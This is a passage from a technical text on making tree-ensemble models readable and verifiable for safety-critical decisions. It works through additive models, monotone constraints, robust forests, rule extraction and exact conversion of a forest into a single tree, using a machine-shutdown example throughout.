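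total = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which developed from the kind of model Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records. Training goes through the features many times, adding a small tree for each feature on every pass. It then adds terms for selected pairs of features.

Suppose a boosted model for the trip machine has five trees with one test each, and the machine trips if the trees' outputs add up to more than 0.

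| Tree | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| T above 80 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| T above 85 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| T above 90 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| v above 5 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| v above 7 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

At a temperature of 88, the three temperature trees give 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3. Adding the trees' outputs at every temperature gives a curve with four steps: −0.7 up to 80 degrees, −0.3 up to 85, 0.3 up to 90 and 0.9 above that. The vibration curve has three steps: −0.6 up to 5, 0 up to 7 and 0.5 above that. At a temperature of 88 and a vibration of 6, the total is 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, so the machine trips.

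These seven numbers give the same answer as the trip forest in all 12 cells. With 500 trees instead of five, the model would still have only two curves, though perhaps with more steps. An expert can see at a glance that both curves rise, and can correct a step that looks wrong, as the doctors could with asthma.

Some proofs also become easy. Above 90 degrees the temperature curve contributes 0.9, and the vibration curve never contributes less than −0.6. The total is then at least 0.3, so the machine always trips above 90 degrees. With a hundred features, a program still only has to add up the lowest value of each curve. Terms for pairs of features complicate this, because two terms that share a feature may reach their lowest values at different values of that feature. Adding the lowest values then gives a cautious limit, which may be lower than the true minimum but never higher.

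An additive model with no terms for pairs of features can't represent every pattern. For example, if two valves are safe when both are open or both are closed, but dangerous when only one is open, a separate curve for each valve can't express this. The model needs a term for the two valves together. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, so it matters which ones the model includes.

Recent comparisons suggest that additive models lose very little accuracy on average. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 data sets. On the 24 real-world sets, the boosted-tree program LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094, EBM had 0.9080, and XGBoost was within 0.0001 of EBM. Across all 40, EBM had the best average rank. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found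 that EBM with four feature pairs ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of regression problems, where the model predicts a number. Billa and colleagues found that EBM and a method that searches for short formulas did best on such problems among the interpretable methods they compared. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also calls EBM competitive with XGBoost and random forests, based on tests that included heart disease data.

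These results are averages, which can hide a data set on which one method does badly, so a team still needs to compare models on its own data. Boosted trees are also no longer the most accurate alternative. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for neural networks pretrained on many tables, reports average accuracies of 0.85 to 0.88 for those networks and 0.83 to 0.86 for boosted trees. A team that insists on a readable model may therefore give up about two percentage points of accuracy, even if its additive model matches XGBoost.

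Additive models can also be larger than they look. In the comparison on 40 data sets, EBM needed an average of 2,278 components, such as lookup-table entries, for each real-world problem. More compact models needed about 94 to 140, and two of them had an AUC 0.006 to 0.014 lower than EBM's on average. A curve with a hundred steps is much easier to take in than a hundred separate rules, but the reviewer still has to decide whether each unexpected dip comes from noise, missing values or a real effect.

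### Submodels that experts approve one by one

In an additive model, the other curves can outweigh one that an expert has approved. Nusser and colleagues also started from additive models but combined the parts with a logical "or" instead of a sum, so that an expert's approval of each part can extend to the whole model.

The program tries small sets of features and trains a classifier on each. It rejects any classifier that misclassifies a training case from the preferred class, then keeps the one that identifies the most cases of the other class. It sets aside the cases this classifier identified and repeats the process on the rest.

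If the preferred class is "leave the airbag alone" and the other class is "fire", the airbag fires only if at least one submodel returns "fire". An expert checks a plot of each submodel to confirm that no harmless event, such as driving over a kerb, falls in its firing region. If every plot passes, no harmless event can fire the airbag. A majority vote would give the same guarantee, but it could overrule a submodel that correctly returned "fire", as in the three-alarm example.

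This guarantee covers only one kind of error. The airbag fires in every serious crash only if the firing regions together cover all such crashes, and no single plot can show that. The designer therefore has to decide before training which error is worse. An expert who approves "fire" for a region of two sensor readings also approves it for every possible reading of the other sensors.

In *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements*, Nusser, Otte and colleagues explain why they developed the method for airbags and belt pretensioners. In a front crash, the system has to trigger the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds, and it can do so only once. That is too fast for anyone to review the decision, so all review must happen beforehand. Crash data are also scarce and leave large regions of possible inputs empty, which limits what testing can show.

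*Multi-Class Modeling with Ensembles of Local Models for Imbalanced Misclassification Costs* (2008), by Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, extends the method to more than two classes by ranking the classes by how serious it is to miss them. One of its data sets concerns where patients should go after surgery. The ensemble first applies the submodels that can return "home", then those that can return "general ward", and assigns all remaining patients to intensive care, the most cautious option.

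The table gives two error rates for four of the six data sets. The first is the share of all cases the model got wrong. The second is the share of critical errors, meaning errors that violate the ranking, such as sending a patient who needs intensive care to the general ward.

| Data (number of submodels) | Two-feature submodels | Support vector machine | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wines (4) | 4.2%, 0.03% | 0.2%, 0.08% | 2.8%, 0.25% |
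| Skin diseases (7) | 6.8%, 0.23% | 0.3%, 0.17% | 3.1%, 0.49% |
| Image textures (11) | 3.8%, 0.55% | 1.1%, 0.58% | 11.0%, 0.72% |
| Patients after surgery (4) | 25.1%, 0.27% | 23.2%, 0.34% | 73.7%, 0.82% |

The submodels made more errors overall than the support vector machine (over 20 times as many for the wines and the skin diseases), but about as few critical ones. For each of these problems, an expert would have to look at 11 plots at most.

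These figures are optimistic because the researchers trained each model on 90% of the data and then measured its errors on the whole data set. The surgery data also cover only 90 patients, so a critical error rate of 0.27% is an average of about a quarter of a patient, and the differences in that row are weak evidence about safety.

Nusser (2009) concludes in *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains* that experts can guarantee that the learned solution is correct because they can interpret the submodels. This seems too strong, because the experts can guarantee only that the ensemble does what they approved, and they may approve a region that is wrong.

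### Monotone constraints

A developer can still build some properties that experts would demand into an ordinary boosted ensemble. For example, a monotone constraint ensures that a rise in temperature never lowers the model's total if all other inputs stay the same.

XGBoost enforces the rule that a machine's score never falls as its temperature rises. While growing each tree, it computes the scores of the two groups a temperature split would create and rejects the split if the hotter group would score lower. This check alone isn't enough, because later splits on other features could break the rule. Suppose a split at 85 degrees gives cooler machines a score of 0.1 and hotter ones 0.5. A further split of the hotter group might then give machines with little vibration a score of 0. The score of such a machine would drop from 0.1 to 0 as the machine heated past 85 degrees.

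To prevent this, the program takes the midpoint of the two scores, here 0.3. Leaves on the cooler side can then score at most 0.3, and leaves on the hotter side must score at least 0.3. The hot machines with little vibration therefore get 0.3 instead of 0. Every tree in the ensemble is now monotone in temperature, so their sum is too.

The developer gets this property without a solver, and one check can then cover many inputs, as it did for the trip forest. The constraint may reduce accuracy where the data contradict it, and the section on proving requirements gives the loss measured in an earthquake study.

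A monotonicity constraint can also build in a mistake. Blood pressure is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so it would be wrong to constrain risk to only rise or only fall with it. The trip machine has a similar problem when a disconnected sensor reads 0. A monotone model that allows the machine to run at 60 degrees must also allow it to run at a reading of 0, whatever the training data show. The engineer needs a separate rule to catch impossible readings before they reach the model.

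### Keeping thresholds apart

Bassan and colleagues showed that reducing the number of trees makes an ensemble easier to check. Making the trees shallower has a more limited benefit. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues note in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that checking robustness remains hard in general even if every tree has only one test. It is hard when a limit applies to the total disturbance across several features, because a program then has to work out which combination of thresholds to cross, like choosing what to pack in a suitcase with a weight limit.

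Calzavara and colleagues therefore restrict the thresholds. They start with why checking trees separately fails. Suppose a feature reads 11 and the reading can be off by up to 2. One tree gives the right answer only above 10, a second only up to 12, and a third has its threshold at 17, so it is not affected. A low reading can make the first tree wrong and a high one can make the second wrong, but no single reading does both, so the forest is safe even though two of its three trees are not.

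Such conflicts cannot occur if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the largest disturbance apart, because a disturbance to one feature can then affect at most one tree. Calzavara and colleagues call a forest that meets this condition large-spread.

The trip forest has temperature thresholds of 80, 85 and 90, each in a different tree. They are 5 degrees apart, so the forest meets the condition for temperature errors of up to 2 degrees. To check a machine at T = 86 and v = 6, where the forest correctly trips, a program finds the smallest temperature error that makes each tree vote to run. Tree A already votes to run, tree C needs an error of 1 degree, and tree B needs 6. Two votes decide the outcome, so an error of 1 degree is enough to keep the machine running. In a forest of 101 trees, the program would sort the trees by the error each one needs and look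 at the 51 with the smallest. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the forest.

Ordinary forests almost never meet the condition, because their trees reuse the same few important thresholds. Calzavara and colleagues found that even two trees from the same forest usually violated it. Their program trains more trees than it needs, starts with a random one and repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with those already chosen on the fewest features. Each time, it moves the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, and discards the tree if this fails. For large forests, it can also divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each group.

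The table compares forests of 101 trees at the largest disturbance tested. A case counts as robust if the forest gets it right and no allowed disturbance changes the answer.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
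| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

For the digits, the restriction made the forest much more robust without reducing its accuracy. For malware, it raised the error rate from 2% to 12%. An ordinary forest of 25 trees also had a 12% error rate, so the restriction cancelled all the accuracy gained by using a larger forest.

Checking became much faster. For the digits, the special program checked all of the roughly 4,200 test images in 129 seconds. A general verifier spent about four hours on the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided. Even with ten minutes per image, it left 166 undecided.

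The method applies only to forests in which each tree casts a whole vote, as *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* points out, so it does not cover software that averages probabilities. It also checks only the neighbourhood of one recorded case at a time, so it does not prove that the machine stops at every temperature above 90. The developer must also know the largest disturbance before training. If the plant later buys a cheaper temperature sensor with an error of up to 3 degrees, thresholds 5 degrees apart are too close together, and the developer must retrain the forest.

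## Extracting an approximate rule set from a forest

All the methods in the previous section require training a new model. A company that already has an accurate forest may prefer to keep it and extract a short set of rules that gives nearly the same answers. The candidate rules come from the paths in the forest's trees, and it is difficult to choose a few from thousands.

*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) gives several reasons for wanting such rules. People may hesitate to rely on a model they don't understand, and engineers may struggle to reprogram hundreds of trees in another language. Mistakes in building the model are also hard to find in a forest, including leakage, where the training data contain information that won't exist yet when the model makes a prediction. If one of the extracted rules for the trip machine were "if a technician has ordered a new bearing,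 trip", an engineer would spot the problem.

### From paths to an ordered list

Most extraction methods use some version of these steps:

1. Collect the conditions along every path in every tree.
2. Score each rule by its coverage (the share of cases that meet its conditions), its error (the share of those cases it gets wrong) and its length (the number of conditions).
3. Drop conditions that make little difference.
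4. Select a few rules.
5. Combine them into a model that answers every input.
6. Measure fidelity, the share of cases on which the rules and the forest agree, using data that played no part in the earlier steps.

Deng's program, inTrees, carries out the first five. Each tree in a forest is trained on only part of the data, so inTrees can ignore the class predicted at the leaf and instead give each rule the most common class among all the training cases that meet its conditions.

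To decide whether a condition is needed, the program removes it and calculates

relative increase = (error without the condition − error with it) / error with it

The program drops a condition from a rule if the relative increase in error without it is below a limit such as 0.05. In Deng's example, a rule with three conditions has an error of 10%. Without the third condition, the error would be 20%, a relative increase of 1, so the condition stays. Without the second, the error would be 10.4%, a relative increase of 0.04, so the program drops that condition.

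This pruning is looser than the kind described earlier for single trees, which removed a condition only if the tree's answer stayed the same for every input. Here the shortened rule can make errors that the original did not, and the calculation counts a needless shutdown and a missed breakdown equally. The pruning is much stricter for a rule with no errors, because the program then divides by a millionth, so a single new error is enough to keep the condition.

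The trip forest shows how the rest of the method works. Deng labels each case with what actually happened, but an engineer who wants to imitate the forest can label it with the forest's answer instead. Suppose there are 1,000 invented readings, spread over the 12 cells like this:

| | v at most 5 | v above 5, up to 7 | v above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T at most 80 | 700, run | 140, run | 10, run |
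| T above 80, up to 85 | 40, run | 16, run | 2, trip |
| T above 85, up to 90 | 20, run | 25, trip | 5, trip |
| T above 90 | 25, trip | 13, trip | 4, trip |

Rule A2, "T at most 90 and v above 7, trip", covers 17 of these readings. The forest lets the machine run in ten of them, because the other trees outvote tree A, so inTrees changes the rule's answer from "trip" to "run". It then drops the condition on strong vibration, which was the rule's original reason for stopping the machine, because "T at most 90, run" has an error of 3%, compared with 41% for the longer rule.

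To build the list, the program picks the rule with the lowest error. If several rules tie, it prefers the one with the highest coverage, and then the shortest. It removes the cases that this rule covers, recalculates every rule's error on the remaining cases and picks again. It stops when no rule does better than a default answer, which is the most common class among the cases left. For the trip forest this gives:

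| Order | Rule | Readings it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T at most 80: run | 850 |
| 2 | T above 90: trip | 42 |
| 3 | v at most 5: run | 60 |
| 4 | T above 85: trip | 30 |
| 5 | T at most 90 and v at most 7: run | 16 |
| 6 | Otherwise: trip | 2 |

The list matches the forest's output in all 12 cells, but exact agreement would be too much to expect with hundreds of trees. Each rule applies only when none of the rules above it does. For example, rule 4 does not stop a machine at T = 88 and v = 3, because rule 3 applies first and allows it to run.

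If the engineer kept only the first four rules, the default would be "run", the forest's output for 16 of the 18 remaining readings. The shorter list would still agree with the forest on 998 of 1,000 readings, but it would miss a shutdown on each of the other two.

Deng tested the method on a simulated game in which a team wins if exactly one of two key players plays. A forest of 100 trees, trained on 100 games, contained 1,835 different sets of conditions, and inTrees reduced them to three rules that describe the game's logic exactly. On 20 public data sets, the ordered list made significantly fewer errors than a single tree on 13 and significantly more on five. These errors were measured against the true outcomes, so they do not show how often the lists agreed with the forests.

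Picking the lowest error first favours rules that cover few cases and happen to get them all right. Deng therefore suggests discarding rules below a minimum coverage, such as 1%. With 1,000 readings, a rule must then cover at least ten. Ten correct cases are still weak evidence, but inTrees would rank such a rule above one with a single error in 600. A higher minimum would make the surviving rules more trustworthy, but it would also remove rules for rare situations, which are often the dangerous ones.

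### Weighted rules

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, adds rules up instead of putting them in order. Its prediction is

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + … + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each r is 1 if the rule's conditions hold and 0 if they don't, and each a is the rule's weight. The terms with b let the prediction rise or fall in a straight line with a feature, which rules alone can only approximate in many small steps. The program chooses the weights that minimise

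Σ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ(Σ|aₖ| + Σ|bⱼ|)

The first part is the prediction error over the training cases. The second part, called a lasso penalty, is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero, which removes their rules from the set.

Friedman and Popescu report that this usually removes 80% to 90% of the terms, but the remaining list can still be long. In one experiment, they typically kept about 500 of the 5,000 rules they took from 500 small trees, and few people would read that many weighted rules. The results were about as accurate as the best tree ensembles they tested.

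In this form, the additive model from the previous section starts at −1.3, adds the weight of each rule that holds, and trips the machine if the total is above 0. The table also gives two measures of importance that Friedman and Popescu propose. If s is the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions, the rule's overall importance is |a| × √(s(1 − s)), and its importance for one particular case is |a| × |r − s|.

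| Rule | Weight | Share of readings | Overall importance | Importance at T = 83, v = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T above 80 | 0.4 | 15.0% | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| T above 85 | 0.6 | 9.2% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| T above 90 | 0.6 | 4.2% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| v above 5 | 0.6 | 21.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| v above 7 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The rule "v above 7" ranks last overall because it applies to only 21 readings. A reviewer with time for four rules would skip it, and the lasso penalty might well remove it. But at T = 83 and v = 8, it matters more than any other rule. Without it, the total would fall from 0.2 to −0.3 and the machine would keep running.

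Friedman and Popescu deliberately make it harder for a rule based on only a few cases to stay in the model, since such a rule can change a lot from one sample to the next. This is sensible for average accuracy but risky if the rare cases are the deadly ones. A reviewer can partly compensate by averaging their second measure over a chosen group, such as all readings with strong vibration, and reading the rules that matter most there, though this cannot recover a rule that the penalty has already removed.

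### Rules that recur across trees

An assessor who has approved a rule set will not want a very different one after the next retraining. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) reports that RuleFit and a related method, node harvest, each produced quite different rule lists when run twice on the same data, because the trees are random.

The SIRUS method keeps the rules that appear in more than a set share of the trees. Two trees almost never choose exactly the same threshold for a continuous measurement, so SIRUS lets them split only at a few fixed points, typically the nine values that divide a feature's records into ten equal groups. It grows about ten times as many trees as a normal forest, and stops when a second run on the same data would share 95% of the rules on average. Finally, it removes rules that follow from more frequent ones and averages the rest.

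SIRUS produced seven rules for the passengers of the Titanic. In one, the estimated chance of survival is 20% for a fare below £10.50 and 50% for a higher fare. The model's AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a random forest. When Bénard and colleagues repeatedly left out a tenth of the data, pairs of the resulting lists shared five or six rules on average.

The fixed split points could be a problem for the trip machine. Only 9.2% of the readings are above 85 degrees, so the highest of the nine temperature thresholds would lie between 80 and 85. The highest vibration threshold would lie between 5 and 7. SIRUS then couldn't produce a rule about temperatures above 90 or vibrations above 7, even if the forest's trees often use those limits. The engineer can allow more split points, but should then check that the rules remain stable.

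### A budget for rules and conditions

A set of ten rules is not much use to a reader if each has seven conditions. RuleFit has no direct way to trade the number of rules against their length, and the estimator of Liu and colleagues adds one. It picks the rules and weights that minimise

½ Σ(yᵢ − prediction for case i)² + (1/2γ) Σ wₖ²

subject to the budget

Σ cₖzₖ ≤ K

Here zₖ is 1 if the program keeps rule k and 0 if not, wₖ is the rule's weight, and γ controls a mild penalty on large weights. If every cₖ is 1, K limits the number of rules. If cₖ is the number of conditions in rule k, K limits the total number of conditions, so a limit of 12 would allow twelve rules with one condition each or three rules with four each. A rule may end partway along a path, but the program cannot keep both that rule and a longer one that extends it in the same tree.

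On the household income data, ten extracted rules reached an R-squared (the share of variation explained) of 0.50, compared with 0.28 for the four-leaf tree and 0.55 for the full ensemble. The rules kept most of the ensemble's advantage over the tree, although part of their advantage presumably comes from having ten rules instead of four.

The medical task was to predict how long 21,023 intensive care admissions would last, using 217 features from the first day. Ten extracted rules reached an R-squared of 0.31, close to the 0.32 of a 1,000-tree ensemble and well above the 0.21 of a single tree. Liu and colleagues present the rules as a scorecard that starts at the average length of stay and adds or subtracts days for each rule that applies. One rule subtracts 1.82 days if a certain ventilator pressure never exceeded 23.35.

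Across 25 data sets, the R-squared of a ten-rule set was typically about 10% lower than the ensemble's. Liu and colleagues recommend extracting sets of several sizes and comparing their accuracy. On one set of wind data, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

R-squared measures how well predictions match the true outcomes, so similar values do not show that the rules imitate the ensemble. In intensive care, both models left more than two thirds of the variation unexplained. In principle, one could rely on lung function and the other on kidney function, and both still reach an R-squared of 0.31.

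### Probabilities that rest on a few cases

Some methods attach a probability to each rule, so a hospital can choose its own cut-off. Obregon (2026) points out in *RCProb* that a rule set can reproduce an ensemble's yes-or-no answers and still give unreliable probabilities. A rule that covers 20 patients, none of whom died, gives a risk of 0%. A common correction adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which raises the risk to 1/22, or 4.5%. If the hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 2%, the correction reverses the decision.

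The search for good rules makes this worse, because it compares many candidates and tends to keep those whose figures look unusually good by chance. Obregon changed an existing extraction program to use corrected probabilities during the search as well as at the end. In tests on 23 data sets, a standard penalty for bad probabilities fell by a median of 72% for random forests and 63% for boosted trees. The new rule sets also had almost 40% fewer rules, with no detectable loss in classification performance.

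### Comparing the methods

An engineer can also ignore the forest's paths and train a small tree, called a surrogate, on its predictions. This requires no access to the forest's internal structure, and the engineer can generate as many inputs as they want for the forest to label.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods of both kinds on 11 simulated problems and 67 public data sets. No method was best overall. The table shows which method performed best on the public data for each aim.

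| Aim | Predicting a number | Predicting a class |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same answers as the forest | SLIM | inTrees |
| Use the same features as the forest | Most representative tree | Most representative tree |
| Stay small | Artificial representative tree | Artificial representative tree |
| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM is a surrogate tree with a small additive formula in each leaf. The most representative tree is the member of the forest that differs least from the others, while an artificial representative tree is a new tree built to resemble them all. For predicting a class, which is what most safety decisions require, Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend inTrees as the general choice and surrogate trees as alternatives. inTrees and RuleFit were the least accurate methods for predicting a number.

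The success of inTrees is a little surprising, because it chooses rules that fit the true outcomes rather than the forest's answers. But it was the only one of the four rule methods in the study that took its rules from the original forest. RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest each grew new trees from the forest's predictions. Node harvest picks overlapping groups of cases from its new trees and predicts a weighted average of the groups a case belongs to.

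These rankings have limits for safety work. Because of the available software, SIRUS and node harvest could be tested only on numerical outcomes, and node harvest produced results for just 13 of 28 such data sets. The researchers did not tune the methods to each data set, and tuning might have changed the order. They also required each leaf of most surrogate trees to hold at least 10% of the training cases, so a danger that occurs in 2 of every 1,000 cases cannot have its own leaf in those trees. The method with the best average rank may still have too little fidelity for a particular use.

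Maintenance also matters to anyone who wants to use these programs. CRAN, the main package archive for the programming language R, removed inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026 because nobody had fixed outstanding problems. It had already removed node harvest in 2022.

### The same answers from different features

Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions while using different features. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was present. RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but used considerably different features. When the task was to predict numbers, a simple linear formula sometimes showed the same mismatch.

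This can happen whenever two features are correlated. Suppose the records for the trip machine also include the motor's electric current, which normally rises with temperature, and the forest does not use the current. A surrogate might learn "trip if the current is above 40 amps" and agree with the forest on 98% of the records. If the coolant leaks, the machine overheats at a normal current, and the surrogate's rule would not stop it, although the forest would. An engineer who had read only the surrogate would also wrongly believe that the machine had no protection against overheating.

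New records from the same plant will not reveal the problem, because current and temperature rise together in those too. The engineer has to take real records, change the current while holding the temperature fixed, and run both models again. The surrogate's prediction will change for some of these records, but the forest's never will.

A rule set can also use the right features and still make the wrong decisions. Mairhöfer and colleagues measured which features each model used, but not whether the thresholds were right. In a simulation with only two features, ten methods scored perfectly on this measure. Any rule set for the trip machine that uses both temperature and vibration could also score perfectly, including one that stops cold machines and lets hot ones run.

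### High fidelity and missed shutdowns

If the engineer trains a single-test surrogate tree on the 1,000 labelled readings, the best choice among the forest's five thresholds is "trip if T is above 85". This rule differs from the forest in two of the 12 cells. For the 20 readings between 85 and 90 degrees with vibration of at most 5, the rule trips and the forest does not. For the two readings between 80 and 85 degrees with vibration above 7, the forest trips and the rule does not. The rule's fidelity is therefore 97.8%.

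The table compares it with other surrogates. It counts a shutdown as missed if the forest would have stopped the machine.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Missed shutdowns | Extra shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four rules of the list, otherwise run | 99.8% | 2 | 0 |
| Trip if T is above 85 | 97.8% | 2 | 20 |
| Never trip | 92.6% | 74 | 0 |
| Trip if T is above 80 | 92.4% | 0 | 76 |

Fidelity gives every case the same weight, and in most safety problems harmless cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones. A surrogate that never stops the machine can therefore have higher fidelity than one that never misses a shutdown but sometimes stops the machine unnecessarily. Fidelity above 90% may only mean that the machine rarely needs to be stopped.

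A better test counts the two kinds of disagreement separately, then measures fidelity within the situations that matter. The forest trips in 11 of the readings with vibration above 7, and the rule "trip if T is above 85" misses two of those trips, or 18%. Its fidelity is zero for readings between 80 and 85 degrees with vibration above 7.

Two or even 11 readings are too few for a reliable estimate, but an engineer can generate more instead of waiting for more dangerous events. Unlike accuracy, fidelity can be measured without knowing what really happened, because it only compares the rule set's output with the forest's, and the forest produces an output for any input. The engineer can generate 3,000 random readings between 80 and 85 degrees with vibration above 7 and run both the forest and the rule set on each. If the outputs always match, the true rate of disagreement among readings generated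 this way is probably below 0.1%. The engineer should repeat this for each dangerous region and for impossible readings, such as a temperature of 0 from a disconnected sensor.

Testing on both sides of every threshold in the forest is also worthwhile, because the forest's output can change only there. Random sampling may still miss a very small region. For some models, a solver can search all inputs for one where the forest triggers a shutdown and the rules do not. If it proves that none exists, the rules trigger a shutdown whenever the forest does.

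### Certifying the rules

Even a carefully tested surrogate cannot be certified in place of the forest. Suppose an assessor approves the rule "trip if T is above 85" and concludes that the machine always stops above 85 degrees. It would if the rule controlled it, but if the forest still does, the machine keeps running at T = 88 and v = 3. Raising the fidelity to 99.8% would leave fewer inputs on which the rule and the forest disagree, but the assessor would not know which ones. Only an exact conversion would avoid this problem.

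The assessor can certify the rules if they replace the forest in use. Their fidelity to the forest then no longer matters, because the rules may be right where the two disagree, but they must be tested against true outcomes. If they do as well as they did for length of stay in intensive care, there is little reason to keep a forest of 1,000 trees.

A small rule set is also much easier to verify formally. Each of ten rules either applies or does not, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For a scorecard or a SIRUS model, a program can calculate the output for every combination that can occur among the inputs the requirement covers, and find any that violates the requirement.

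If the ten rules miss too many breakdowns, the developer can allow more rules and test again. If the rule set becomes too long to read before it is safe enough, the forest has to stay in use, and the assessor needs evidence about the forest itself.

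## Converting a forest exactly into one tree or diagram

An exact conversion rewrites the forest as a single tree or diagram that gives the same answer on every possible input, so anything an engineer proves about its answers also holds for the forest. Such a conversion always exists, but the result can be far larger than the forest.

### Twelve cells and one small tree

The thresholds of any ensemble divide the input space into cells, as they do in the trip forest, and the ensemble gives the same answer everywhere within a cell. This is true whether the software counts votes, averages probabilities or adds up scores. A single tree that tested every threshold could separate all the cells and give the forest's answer in each one.

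Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest tree that does this. They count cells and also regions, which are boxes made of neighbouring cells. Each node of a tree corresponds to a region, namely the inputs that can reach it. If feature j has hⱼ thresholds, the counts are

cells = product over all features of (hⱼ + 1)

regions = product over all features of (hⱼ + 1)(hⱼ + 2)/2

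The trip forest's 12 cells form 10 × 6 = 60 regions. A forest with twenty features and fifty thresholds on each has about 10³⁴ cells, which form about 10⁶² regions.

A tree with six leaves can express all three situations in which the trip forest stops the machine. It tests whether v is above 5, then, if necessary, whether v is above 7, and finally compares the temperature with one limit.

| Vibration | Run | Trip |
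|---|---|---|
| At most 5 | T at most 90 | T above 90 |
| Above 5, up to 7 | T at most 85 | T above 85 |
| Above 7 | T at most 80 | T above 80 |

An engineer can see at once that the temperature limit falls as vibration rises, which is hard to see in the eight rules of the original trees.

No smaller tree is equivalent to the forest. The forest lets the machine run at (T, v) = (75, 8), (83, 6) and (88, 3). Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and any box that contains two of these points also contains a point where the forest trips. For example, a box containing the first two also contains (83, 8). The tree therefore needs at least three leaves for "run". By the same argument, the points (83, 8), (88, 6) and (95, 3) require at least three leaves for "trip". A tree with two levels of tests has at most four leaves, so a tree with six needs at least three levels.

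### How a program finds the smallest tree

The simplest conversion pastes a copy of tree B onto every leaf of tree A, then a copy of tree C onto every leaf of the result. The final tree has one leaf for each combination of the original trees' leaves, including combinations that no input can reach. Its construction also shows that the smallest tree is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. Vidal and colleagues prove that some forests need that much depth.

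Their program uses dynamic programming, which means that it solves each subproblem once, stores the answer and reuses it. Here the subproblems are the regions:

depth(region) = 0 if the forest gives the same answer throughout the region

depth(region) = 1 + the smallest value, over all thresholds, of max(depth(lower part), depth(upper part)) otherwise

Suppose the program starts with the whole plane and splits it at a temperature of 85. Each part needs two more levels of tests, so this split gives a tree of depth three. The program then uses two facts to save work.

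A region never needs a deeper tree than a region that contains it. Each part needs depth two, so the whole plane needs at least depth two. The program already has a tree of depth three, so it only has to check whether depth two is possible.

The same fact rules out the other temperature thresholds. Raising the split from 85 to 90 would enlarge the lower part, which would still need at least two levels, so the total could not fall below three. Lowering the split to 80 would enlarge the upper part, with the same result. In general, the program can search a feature's thresholds by repeatedly halving the range. For the trip forest, it then tries the two vibration thresholds, finds no tree with fewer than three levels, and stops after trying three of the five thresholds for the first test.

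The tree it returns may start with temperature instead of vibration. Above 85 degrees, this version trips if v is above 5 or T is above 90. At or below 85, it trips only if v is above 7 and T is above 80. It also has six leaves and depth three, though it is harder to read than the version in the table.

To minimise the number of leaves instead of the depth, the program adds the sizes of the two parts rather than taking the larger. This version takes longer because it can't use the halving trick.

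### Why no fast method is likely

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard. As in the earlier proof about forests, they turn a logical formula into one tree for each group of conditions and add constant trees, one fewer than the number of groups. This time the formula is true when every group has at least one true condition among its three. The constant trees vote "false", so the forest returns "true" only if the trees for all the groups do.

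If no input satisfies the formula, the forest always returns "false", and the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf. A fast method for finding the smallest tree would therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied.

The same proof shows that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard. An assessor who receives both from a developer therefore has no method guaranteed to confirm the match quickly. The assessor should ask for the program's proof or run an independent check.

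### The results of 2020

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six data sets. Each forest had ten trees of depth three. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last column shows what remained of the shallowest tree after pruning.

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the shallowest tree | Fewest leaves possible | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
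| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsar signals | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

For the pulsar signals, the single tree was smaller than the forest and almost short enough for a person to check. For breast cancer, it had 37 times as many leaves as the forest, far more than the ten or so that a person can review. Depth grew much less than the number of leaves. The trees in each forest had 30 levels of tests in total, while the shallowest single trees had 9.3 on average.

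A tree of 2,279 leaves is still useful to a program. To prove that a forest meets a requirement, the program can check every leaf of the equivalent tree in a fraction of a second. The conversion is the harder computation, but it only needs to be done once, however many requirements are checked.

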